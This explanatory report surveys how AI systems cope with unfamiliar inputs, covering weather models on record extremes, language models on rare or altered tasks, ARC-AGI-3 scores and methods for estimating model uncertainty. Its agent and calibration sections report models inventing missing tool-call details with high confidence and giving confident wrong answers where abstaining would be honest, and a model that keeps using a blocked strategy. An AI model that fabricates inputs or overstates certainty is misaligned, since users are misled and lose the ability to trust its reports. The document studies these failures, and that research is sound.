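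Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped. Sun and colleagues trained one version of the model without strong storms in the western Pacific and another without those in the North Atlantic. Each version forecast that Category 5 storms would intensify in the region where it had seen no strong storms, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the model trained on everything. It did worse on the others, possibly because it had seen fewer strong storms in total.

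Real cyclones obey a physical balance between wind and pressure. Neither the full model nor the one trained without strong storms reproduced this balance near the storm's centre. Since the full model still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, missing examples explain the other model's failure better than missing physics does. Adding simulated storms to the training data might therefore help more than enforcing the balance.

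### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. According to ERA5, an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours over a box 100 kilometres on each side. The highest value for that box in the training data of the main AI models was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, both predicted more than 50 millimetres. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well. The two AI forecasts are strong evidence that such models can predict more rain than the local maximum in their training data.

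Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, proposed that the AI models had learned from similar storms elsewhere, a process they call translocation. The storm was out-of-distribution for Dubai, but the training data contained many storms of the same kind elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more.

To test the idea, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped rainfall at 30 millimetres in 12 hours for similar storms outside the Dubai area. They left Dubai's own history unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for the 2024 event fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, so examples from other places had clearly influenced the original forecast. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the altered data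 still included the strong storms and therefore also taught GraphCast that such storms bring no more than 30 millimetres. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it removed the storms altogether.

GraphCast also underestimated some events within its training range. The five heaviest rainfalls from comparable storms between 2020 and 2023 all exceeded 90 millimetres in 12 hours, but its five-day forecasts for them reached only 30 to 60 millimetres. Its training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres.

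Part of the cause is blurring. If a model predicts a narrow band of heavy rain slightly in the wrong place, squared error penalises it once for rain that did not fall and again for rain that it missed. A broad band of moderate rain gives a smaller error, so training favours it, especially at long lead times when the exact position is hard to predict. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai show this effect, peaking at around 25 millimetres five days ahead but at 44 one day ahead. The event was equally rare in the training data at both lead times, so rarity cannot explain the difference.

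### Have newer models closed the gap?

Zhang and colleagues tested AI models that issue a single forecast. Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. If 5 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the ensemble's estimated chance of a new record is 10%. The individual forecasts don't have to be averages, so ensembles largely avoid the problem of comparing an average with an extreme. Zhang and colleagues thought that AI ensembles would probably have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data, but later tests on heat mostly suggest otherwise.

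*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares 2022 forecasts over land from two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

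Those figures use ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, and the results were mixed when ERA5 was used instead. The AI ensembles again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but 50–52% of the heat records at those stations were hotter than every member of a given AI ensemble. For the physics-based ensemble, the share was 62–63%.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on 2022 records, mainly against ERA5. They used a score that combines the probability and size of a record. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% on heat and 34–41% on cold. Three also did better on wind, but a smaller version of GenCast did 29% worse. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat came from cases where no record occurred and the physics-based ensemble had given too much probability to one. Reducing such false alarms is useful, but it is different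 from better forecasting the records that do occur. For the most extreme cold, however, all four AI ensembles also did better on the records that occurred.

General AI weather models are still weak at forecasting cyclone winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025. But FGN underestimated the cyclones' peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. One likely reason is that ERA5, the main source of training data, understates the strongest cyclone winds.

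More suitable data seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, intensity and size gained an average of at least one day of lead time over leading operational models. Because this result is an average across storms, it does not show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in its data.

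Another approach is to combine AI and physics-based models. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and found that hybrid systems gave some of the largest and most consistent improvements. Some hybrids use machine learning to correct a physics-based forecast, and others link an AI forecast to a physics-based model. Wessel and colleagues tested a simple statistical correction of ECMWF's ensemble, based on its errors in 2018 and 2019. The correction reduced the share of heat records that exceeded every forecast in the ensemble from 39–45% to 9–16%. That is about as low as for the AI ensembles, which still gave better probabilities.

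Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still outperform AI models on record-breaking events, though they describe the evidence as narrow. Their formal review covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it leaves out the October 2026 preprints on AI ensembles. When those preprints are included, AI ensembles appear at least competitive with physics-based models on record heat and cold, while the results for extreme wind are mixed.

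Nearly all of this evidence concerns local records. Britain first reached 40°C in July 2022, but that temperature is common in hotter countries, so a model trained on global data had many such days in its training data. The FourCastNet experiment is closer to a test of an event with no precedent anywhere, and the model failed. Nobody has yet published a similar experiment on the newest ensembles, so their success with local records does not show that they would do better than FourCastNet on such an event.

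## Do large language models cope better with unfamiliar tasks?

Weather models can forecast a local record because their training data include similar weather elsewhere. Large language models (LLMs) are trained on much broader data. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and, in newer models, to solve problems. People can put almost any task into words, so LLMs often receive requests that their developers never foresaw.

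### Breadth against frequency

Optimists argue that very few tasks are out of reach for large language models (LLMs), partly because their training text is so broad. A Chinese road sign lies outside the training distribution of a European sign detector, but an LLM's training text probably includes descriptions of it. Users can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt, the text they give the model. If a prompt explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can often apply them without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before answering, so they can break an unfamiliar task into familiar parts. The product of two random eight-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared in the training text, but working it out takes only single-digit multiplication and addition.

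The opposing argument is that training to predict text leaves LLMs with a lasting bias toward common text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that LLMs would do better on tasks that are common on the internet than on equally difficult rare ones. They also expected higher accuracy when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable.

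*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the prediction about answers to Bayes' theorem:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

When a model decodes a cipher, only one sentence fits the coded message, so the first factor should be zero for every other sentence, and it should not matter how common the right one is. But if the model decodes imperfectly, several sentences remain possible and the second factor matters. Suppose the model's decoding favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 10 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text, the combined odds favour the wrong sentence by 10 to 1.

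### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence in a shift of 12, it produced a fluent but incorrect sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse.

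The probability of the answer also made a large difference to GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the answer was probable and 53% when it was improbable. Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

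The same team repeated the study in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the task or the answer was common. It also wrote longer reasoning for the uncommon cases.

Better reliability at each step explains much of this improvement. The sentence about the beginning has 42 letters. A model that decodes each letter correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole sentence right only 43% of the time. At 99.9% per letter, the figure is 96%, which leaves few errors that a preference for common text could influence. Models are now close to that point in letter counting, which was also difficult for GPT-4. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models, with 3,000 attempts in total per setting,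 counted correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. The test did not compare common with rare answers, but the 20 errors in 3,000 attempts with high reasoning leave little room for a difference.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Even a rare version of a task may appear in the training text, but researchers can make a task less familiar by changing a well-known rule and stating the new one in the prompt. In ordinary arithmetic, multiplication comes before addition, so 2 + 3 × 4 is 14. If addition comes first, the answer is 20. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used changes of this kind to test two small models, with 7 billion and 3 billion weights. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. In one example, the model still used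 the standard order of operations. The paper concludes that models reproduce memorised material, but both models still solved more than a third of the altered problems, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

How well a model copes seems to depend on how it was trained. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tested models on stories about what people think and want, after changing a word such as "like" to "dislike" to reverse the correct answer. Scores fell by 14 to 17 percentage points for models trained to imitate example answers, and by 5 to 8 for models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. Most of the remaining errors by the reinforcement-trained models came from edits that had made the right answer ambiguous.

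A drop in accuracy can have causes other than memorisation. GSM-Symbolic, a test from 2024, changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined it and found that the pattern of errors differed between small models. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral seemed to be repeating learned patterns. Others had trouble with larger numbers, which make a sum harder whether or not it is familiar. Llama-3-8B's errors looked more like interference between following the wording and doing the calculation.

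Reasoning does not protect against every change. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics questions, with and without a red herring (a piece of misleading information). The models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the red herring lowered their accuracy about as much as it lowered the others', though the data don't rule out a modest difference in either direction. It is harder to tell whether a model that passes an altered test has adapted to it or has trained on many others like it.

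### Undisclosed training data

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check how familiar a task is to a model. Outsiders can estimate the task's frequency from public web text, as McCoy and colleagues did, but this estimate misses private data and the problems that developers generate for training.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how training on generated puzzles can make a secret test less reliable. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles similar to the published ones, solve them and check the answers with a program, and then trains the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, some of which may closely resemble the secret ones even if nobody has leaked anything.

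The foundation has evidence that something like this happened with its own early tests. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second. The data files represent colours as numbers. During one evaluation, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its colours. This suggests that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, but it does not show how much of the model's score came from that material.

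Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen quickly. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects so that cultural or language knowledge would not help. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate programs.

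The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with the number people need on a first attempt, so it penalises blind trial and error. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

The best models scored below 1% in March. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July (ARC Prize, *Results*), and GPT-6 Astra came close to 100% in September. The table gives later standings from ARC Prize and Faisal.

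| Model | Date listed (2026) | Standard setup | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The best scores for the OpenAI and Google models come from a setup that also preserves their earlier reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that preserving this reasoning mattered more than adding extra reasoning. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% when it kept its earlier work. In one run at the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

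Some older models improved greatly without any new training, so the improvement cannot all be due to developers training on thousands of similar games between March and September, though they may have done so. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, then had the same model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. The score rose to 95.35%, partly because they reran the games with weaker scores using more reasoning and kept the better result.

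*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much smaller system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It was built on an openly available model and ran without internet access. Its agents tried short series of actions and recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Its weights were not trained on the test games. This is good evidence that models can go well beyond following rules stated in a prompt and learn new ones from their own experiments.

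Many smaller models still cope poorly with unfamiliar tasks. Inkling 2 Small, listed on 5 November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap may be partly because the older puzzles are more familiar and partly because ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Even when a model's training data is secret, the answer to an unsolved problem cannot be in it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's checks in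 *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed a broader result that covers a family of related functions.

The proof rules out the strongest version of the frequency argument, that LLMs can only retrieve or lightly rearrange what they have read. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar subjects. Mathematicians have written about the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the training text covers the problem and many of the relevant techniques thoroughly. Alpöge also guided the approach. One famous success also can't show how often models succeed, because that requires counting the problems they tried and failed to solve.

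Success in mathematics did not automatically carry over to simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about networks, when it scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3. In one of the games, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. Its low score therefore came partly from the software around it, which discarded its earlier reasoning.

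In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation argued that AI reasoning works in domains where the model already has enough knowledge and gets exact feedback on whether an answer is right. The proofs fit this account well, since mathematics has a vast literature and Lean rejects every invalid step. The later results on ARC-AGI-3 fit the knowledge condition less well, because knowledge of the world is of little use in the games. They still fit the feedback condition, because a game shows the result of every action and ends the level when the player has won.

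### Obstacles in the middle of a task

Many practical surprises come without such feedback. An agent may be halfway through a routine job when a tool stops working, a button moves on a website, or two documents contradict each other. It has to detect that something is different before it can respond. ARC-AGI-3 games hardly test this. Everything is new at the start of a game, so the model has every reason to explore. Later levels introduce new mechanics, but the surroundings change only when the player acts, and ARC Prize describes the rules and goals as deterministic and closed-ended.

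Singh and colleagues came closer to testing models on unfamiliar tasks by changing the computer so that a strategy that had worked before was blocked. Telling the models about the change recovered most of the lost performance, so their main difficulty was working out what had changed rather than finding another strategy. However, Grok-4.20 often detected a change and still kept using its old strategy.

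Agents can also act without information they need. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, studied small models that make tool calls, which are structured commands to other software. For example, a user might say only "I want to fly to Sydney" when the booking tool also needs a departure city and a date. The agent should ask for them. In 303 test cases, Qwen3-4B invented at least one such detail 35% of the time and chose the wrong tool another 23% of the time. On 522 cases with a different set of tools, the figures were 21% and 3%. The researchers chose the first group of scenarios to provoke the error, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

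Partial information could make the problem worse. If a user gave a time of 2 pm and the tool also required a full date, the agent sometimes kept the time and made up the date. The models often gave their invented values a probability above 80%, so a check for low confidence would have missed these mistakes. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh blame training that strongly rewards following instructions and completing tasks. They added a component that blocked suspect calls and named the invented detail, which helped the agent correct itself. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, too, the agent did better after something outside it pointed out the problem.

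Training on averages gives rare cases little weight, which may help explain why agents do not check for failures more often. Checking after every step also takes time, and it usually finds nothing if tools seldom fail in training. Developers can make checking more worthwhile by including many more failures in training, but they can only include failures they can think of.

The strongest models may already be better at noticing unannounced changes. In one ARC-AGI-3 game with moving patrols, GPT-6 Astra wrote a small program to compare its predictions with what it saw, a check that would also reveal many unannounced changes. But it knew the game was unfamiliar, and it had extra tools for running code. Scores on new games also don't reliably predict how an agent handles a blocked route. GPT-5.5 usually revised its strategy in the experiments by Singh and colleagues, yet it scored only 0.43%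 on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

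## Can a model say how unsure it is?

Most models can attach a probability to each answer. If those probabilities were reliable, users would know which answers to check, and an agent could ask for help before making a mistake. But the models that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested often gave invented details a probability above 80%. Researchers have found ways to correct these probabilities and to supplement them with other signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between models. These methods work best on cases like the ones developers used to set them up.

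### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the average forecast should equal the share of rainy days. A stricter standard, which the statistician Philip Dawid introduced in 1982, applies to every level of forecast. It should rain on about 10% of the days with a 10% forecast and about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

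The usual measure, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group a model's predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the group's share of the predictions. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and 400 with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

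A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Calibration error is also an average, so, like accuracy, it hides rare failures. If a model is wrong about 1 input in 1,000 while giving a confidence of 99%, those inputs add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the calibration error.

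Very small probabilities are hard to check. Suppose a model estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault on each of 10,000 uses. The chance of seeing no faults is 37% if the estimate is correct and 14% if the true probability is twice as high, so seeing none is only weak evidence for the lower probability.

### Correcting probabilities after training

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened even as networks became more accurate. The networks were usually overconfident. One reason is that a network that classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by making its probabilities more extreme.

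The simplest repair is temperature scaling. As *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes, it divides all of a classifier's scores by a constant *T* before they become probabilities. With two classes, a score difference of 4 gives a probability of 98%. If *T* is 2, the difference becomes 2 and the probability 88%. Developers choose the *T* that gives the highest probability to the correct answers on examples held out from training. The order of the scores stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change. The 2017 paper found that temperature scaling was the fastest of the repairs it tested and often the most effective.

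Temperature scaling adjusts every input's scores by the same factor, however unfamiliar the input, so it cannot correct the extreme confidence a network may show far from its training data. For example, halving a score difference of 20 still leaves a probability of 99.995%.

### Ensembles

Another approach is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities, and their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from lack of knowledge.

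Researchers usually measure both with entropy. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy of a probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when *p* is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when the answer is certain. The ensemble's total uncertainty is the entropy of its averaged prediction. The average of the members' own entropies estimates the aleatoric part, which comes from chance in the world, and the epistemic part is whatever remains:

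epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of the members' H

| Members' probabilities | Averaged prediction | Total (bits) | Members' average (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two ensembles both predict 50%, but they call for different responses. Members that give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have learned conflicting rules, and more data on similar cases might settle which is right. When all three members give 0.5, the calculation attributes all the uncertainty to chance.

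That reading can be wrong. In Young's example of a region with no training data, a single hidden coin flip fixes every answer, so all the uncertainty there is epistemic. But if every ensemble member returned 0.5 there, the calculated epistemic part would be zero. This could easily happen with networks whose outputs drift towards the average training answer on unfamiliar inputs, because members trained on the same data would drift towards the same value. The third row of the table shows a worse case, in which the ensemble appears almost certain because its members share a mistake, as AI weather models often did on record-breaking weather.

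### Conformal prediction

A conformal predictor returns a set of answers instead of a single one, or a range if the answer is a number. It constructs the sets so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, will contain the correct answer. The most common version works on top of any trained model:

1. Set aside some calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training. Suppose there are 99.
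2. Give each case a score for how badly the correct answer fits the model's prediction. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. With *n* cases and a 90% target, its position is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. For 99 cases that is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

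If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If a model gives an animal a 60% probability of being a dog, 25% a fox, 10% a cat and 5% a wolf, the set would be "dog or fox".

An argument about rank explains the choice of the 90th score. The new case and the 99 calibration cases make 100 in all. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct answer. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

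The argument requires the calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. The model does not have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor model will produce large sets of little use.

The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage of a particular cut-off typically varies by about 3 percentage points either way, so an unlucky developer might get 86%. With 9,999 cases, it typically varies by about 0.3 points.

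The average also includes every kind of case, which matters more for rare events. Suppose one subgroup makes up 1% of cases and the sets never contain the correct answer for it. If they contain the correct answer for 90.9% of the other cases, overall coverage is 0.99 × 90.9%, or 90%, and the guarantee holds. Even a 99% target allows the method to fail on every case in the subgroup if it never fails on any other case.

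Developers can calibrate each subgroup separately, but only if they identify it in advance and collect enough examples of it. A 90% target requires at least 9 calibration cases from the subgroup, and a 99% target at least 99. With fewer, the calculated position lies beyond the last score, so only a set containing every possible answer keeps the guarantee. If a subgroup makes up 1% of cases, developers need a sample of about 900 to get 9 examples.

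### When the cases change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of these uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. For images, they increased the shift in stages, for example by adding more blur or noise. Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did well on ordinary test data but did worse than other methods under shift, because *T* had been chosen using unshifted examples. Ensembles were generally the most robust, and as few as five networks gave much of the benefit.

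Two years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that some newer image models were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, and that their calibration suffered less under shift. The largest improvements came from designs that did not use convolutions, the small sliding filters of earlier image networks. Calibration therefore does not have to decline as accuracy improves, as it had in the 2017 paper. But a model whose calibration deteriorates less on altered photographs is still far from giving reliable probabilities for every input.

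In Wessel and colleagues' 2026 tests on record heat, the record temperature often fell outside the range of even the better ensembles. Correcting the physics-based ensemble for its errors in earlier years helped a great deal, so a correction fitted to past weather can sometimes help with new extremes.

The conformal guarantee no longer applies once the cases stop being exchangeable. Suppose developers calibrate a vision system on daytime pictures, where 10% of the scores exceed the cut-off. If 30% exceed it at night, the sets will contain the correct answer only 70% of the time, and users will not find out until somebody checks the answers. If a picture shows a new class that the system cannot give as an answer, the set will never contain the correct answer.

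Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee after a covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. The method requires knowing how much more common each kind of input has become, and it cannot help with inputs that never occur among the calibration cases.

In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed adjusting the target after every prediction. In a typical setting, the method raises a 90% target by 0.9 percentage points after each miss and lowers it by 0.1 points after each success, so the changes balance when there are nine successes for each miss. It works for any sequence of events, but only if the correct answers arrive soon after the predictions. It also controls only the long-run success rate, so an electricity company could have correct ranges on 90% of days and still be wrong on every day with a severe storm.

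### Comparing a language model's answers

Large language models calculate a probability for each possible next word, but those probabilities are hard to use for judging whether an answer is true. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" all mean the same thing, and the model divides its probability among them. An answer can therefore have a low probability just because there are many ways to phrase it.

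Semantic entropy estimates a model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar and colleagues put the same question to a model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second language model then compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. The uncertainty estimate is the entropy of the answers' distribution across these groups. Ten different wordings of "Paris" form one group and have an entropy of zero, whereas counting each wording separately would give 3.3 bits. Six answers of Paris and four of Lyon would give 0.97 bits.

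Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Entropy that ignored meaning ranked the wrong answer higher 69% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

The method is good at catching arbitrary inventions, but it can miss errors that a model repeats. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The entropy was 1.58 bits, the highest possible with three answers. When they asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, yet two groups of answers have an entropy of at most 1 bit. If the model had said 2 every time, the entropy would have been zero.

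The method therefore can't detect mistakes that the model repeats across samples. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers need not come from random guessing, and that models can reproduce common human misconceptions. The reverse problem arises when a question has many correct answers, such as "Name a city in Sweden", because high entropy is then harmless. Sampling ten answers also takes roughly ten times as much computation as producing one.

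There is evidence that models' own confidence is informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave GPT-4o the option of declining to answer. The model's calibrated confidence predicted when it would decline far better than the difficulty of the question did. It declined half the time when its confidence was about 77%, and the rate rose gradually as confidence fell. Other models behaved similarly. A model can therefore have a usable signal of uncertainty and still answer many questions wrongly, if its training has led it to require too little confidence before answering.

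### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to both stages of training. In the first stage, learning to predict text tends to make a model well calibrated. If multiplying a group of its probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, further training will usually make that change. But calibration does not prevent false statements. A model with no information about somebody's birthday might give each date a probability of 1 in 365, which is perfectly calibrated, but any date it produces will almost certainly be wrong.

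Rare facts are the main difficulty. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts will be at least about the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But a program could avoid these errors by looking up answers in a database and returning "I don't know" to any question the database doesn't cover.

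The second stage of training could teach a model to do the same, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, which is still more than 0, so a developer who wants a high score should train the model to guess every time. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and on the tenth it could score lower than a fair answer that contained false statements.

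Their remedy is to write a confidence threshold *t* into the instructions of existing tests and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the model's probability of being right is above the threshold. Some national examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated openly because the model otherwise has no information about how much caution the test requires.

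The proof about test scores is sound, but it doesn't show how much guessing would fall if the scoring changed. Other parts of training may also contribute to guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. In an early result that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably worse afterwards, which fits both explanations.

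### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, that penalises wrong guesses. Models answer difficult factual questions without access to search or other tools. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention scores 0. This scoring matches a confidence threshold of 50%, although the instructions do not state a number. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

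The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The table shows results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

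| Model | Reasoning setting | Reported (2026) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 28 October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 28 October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 28 October | 50% |
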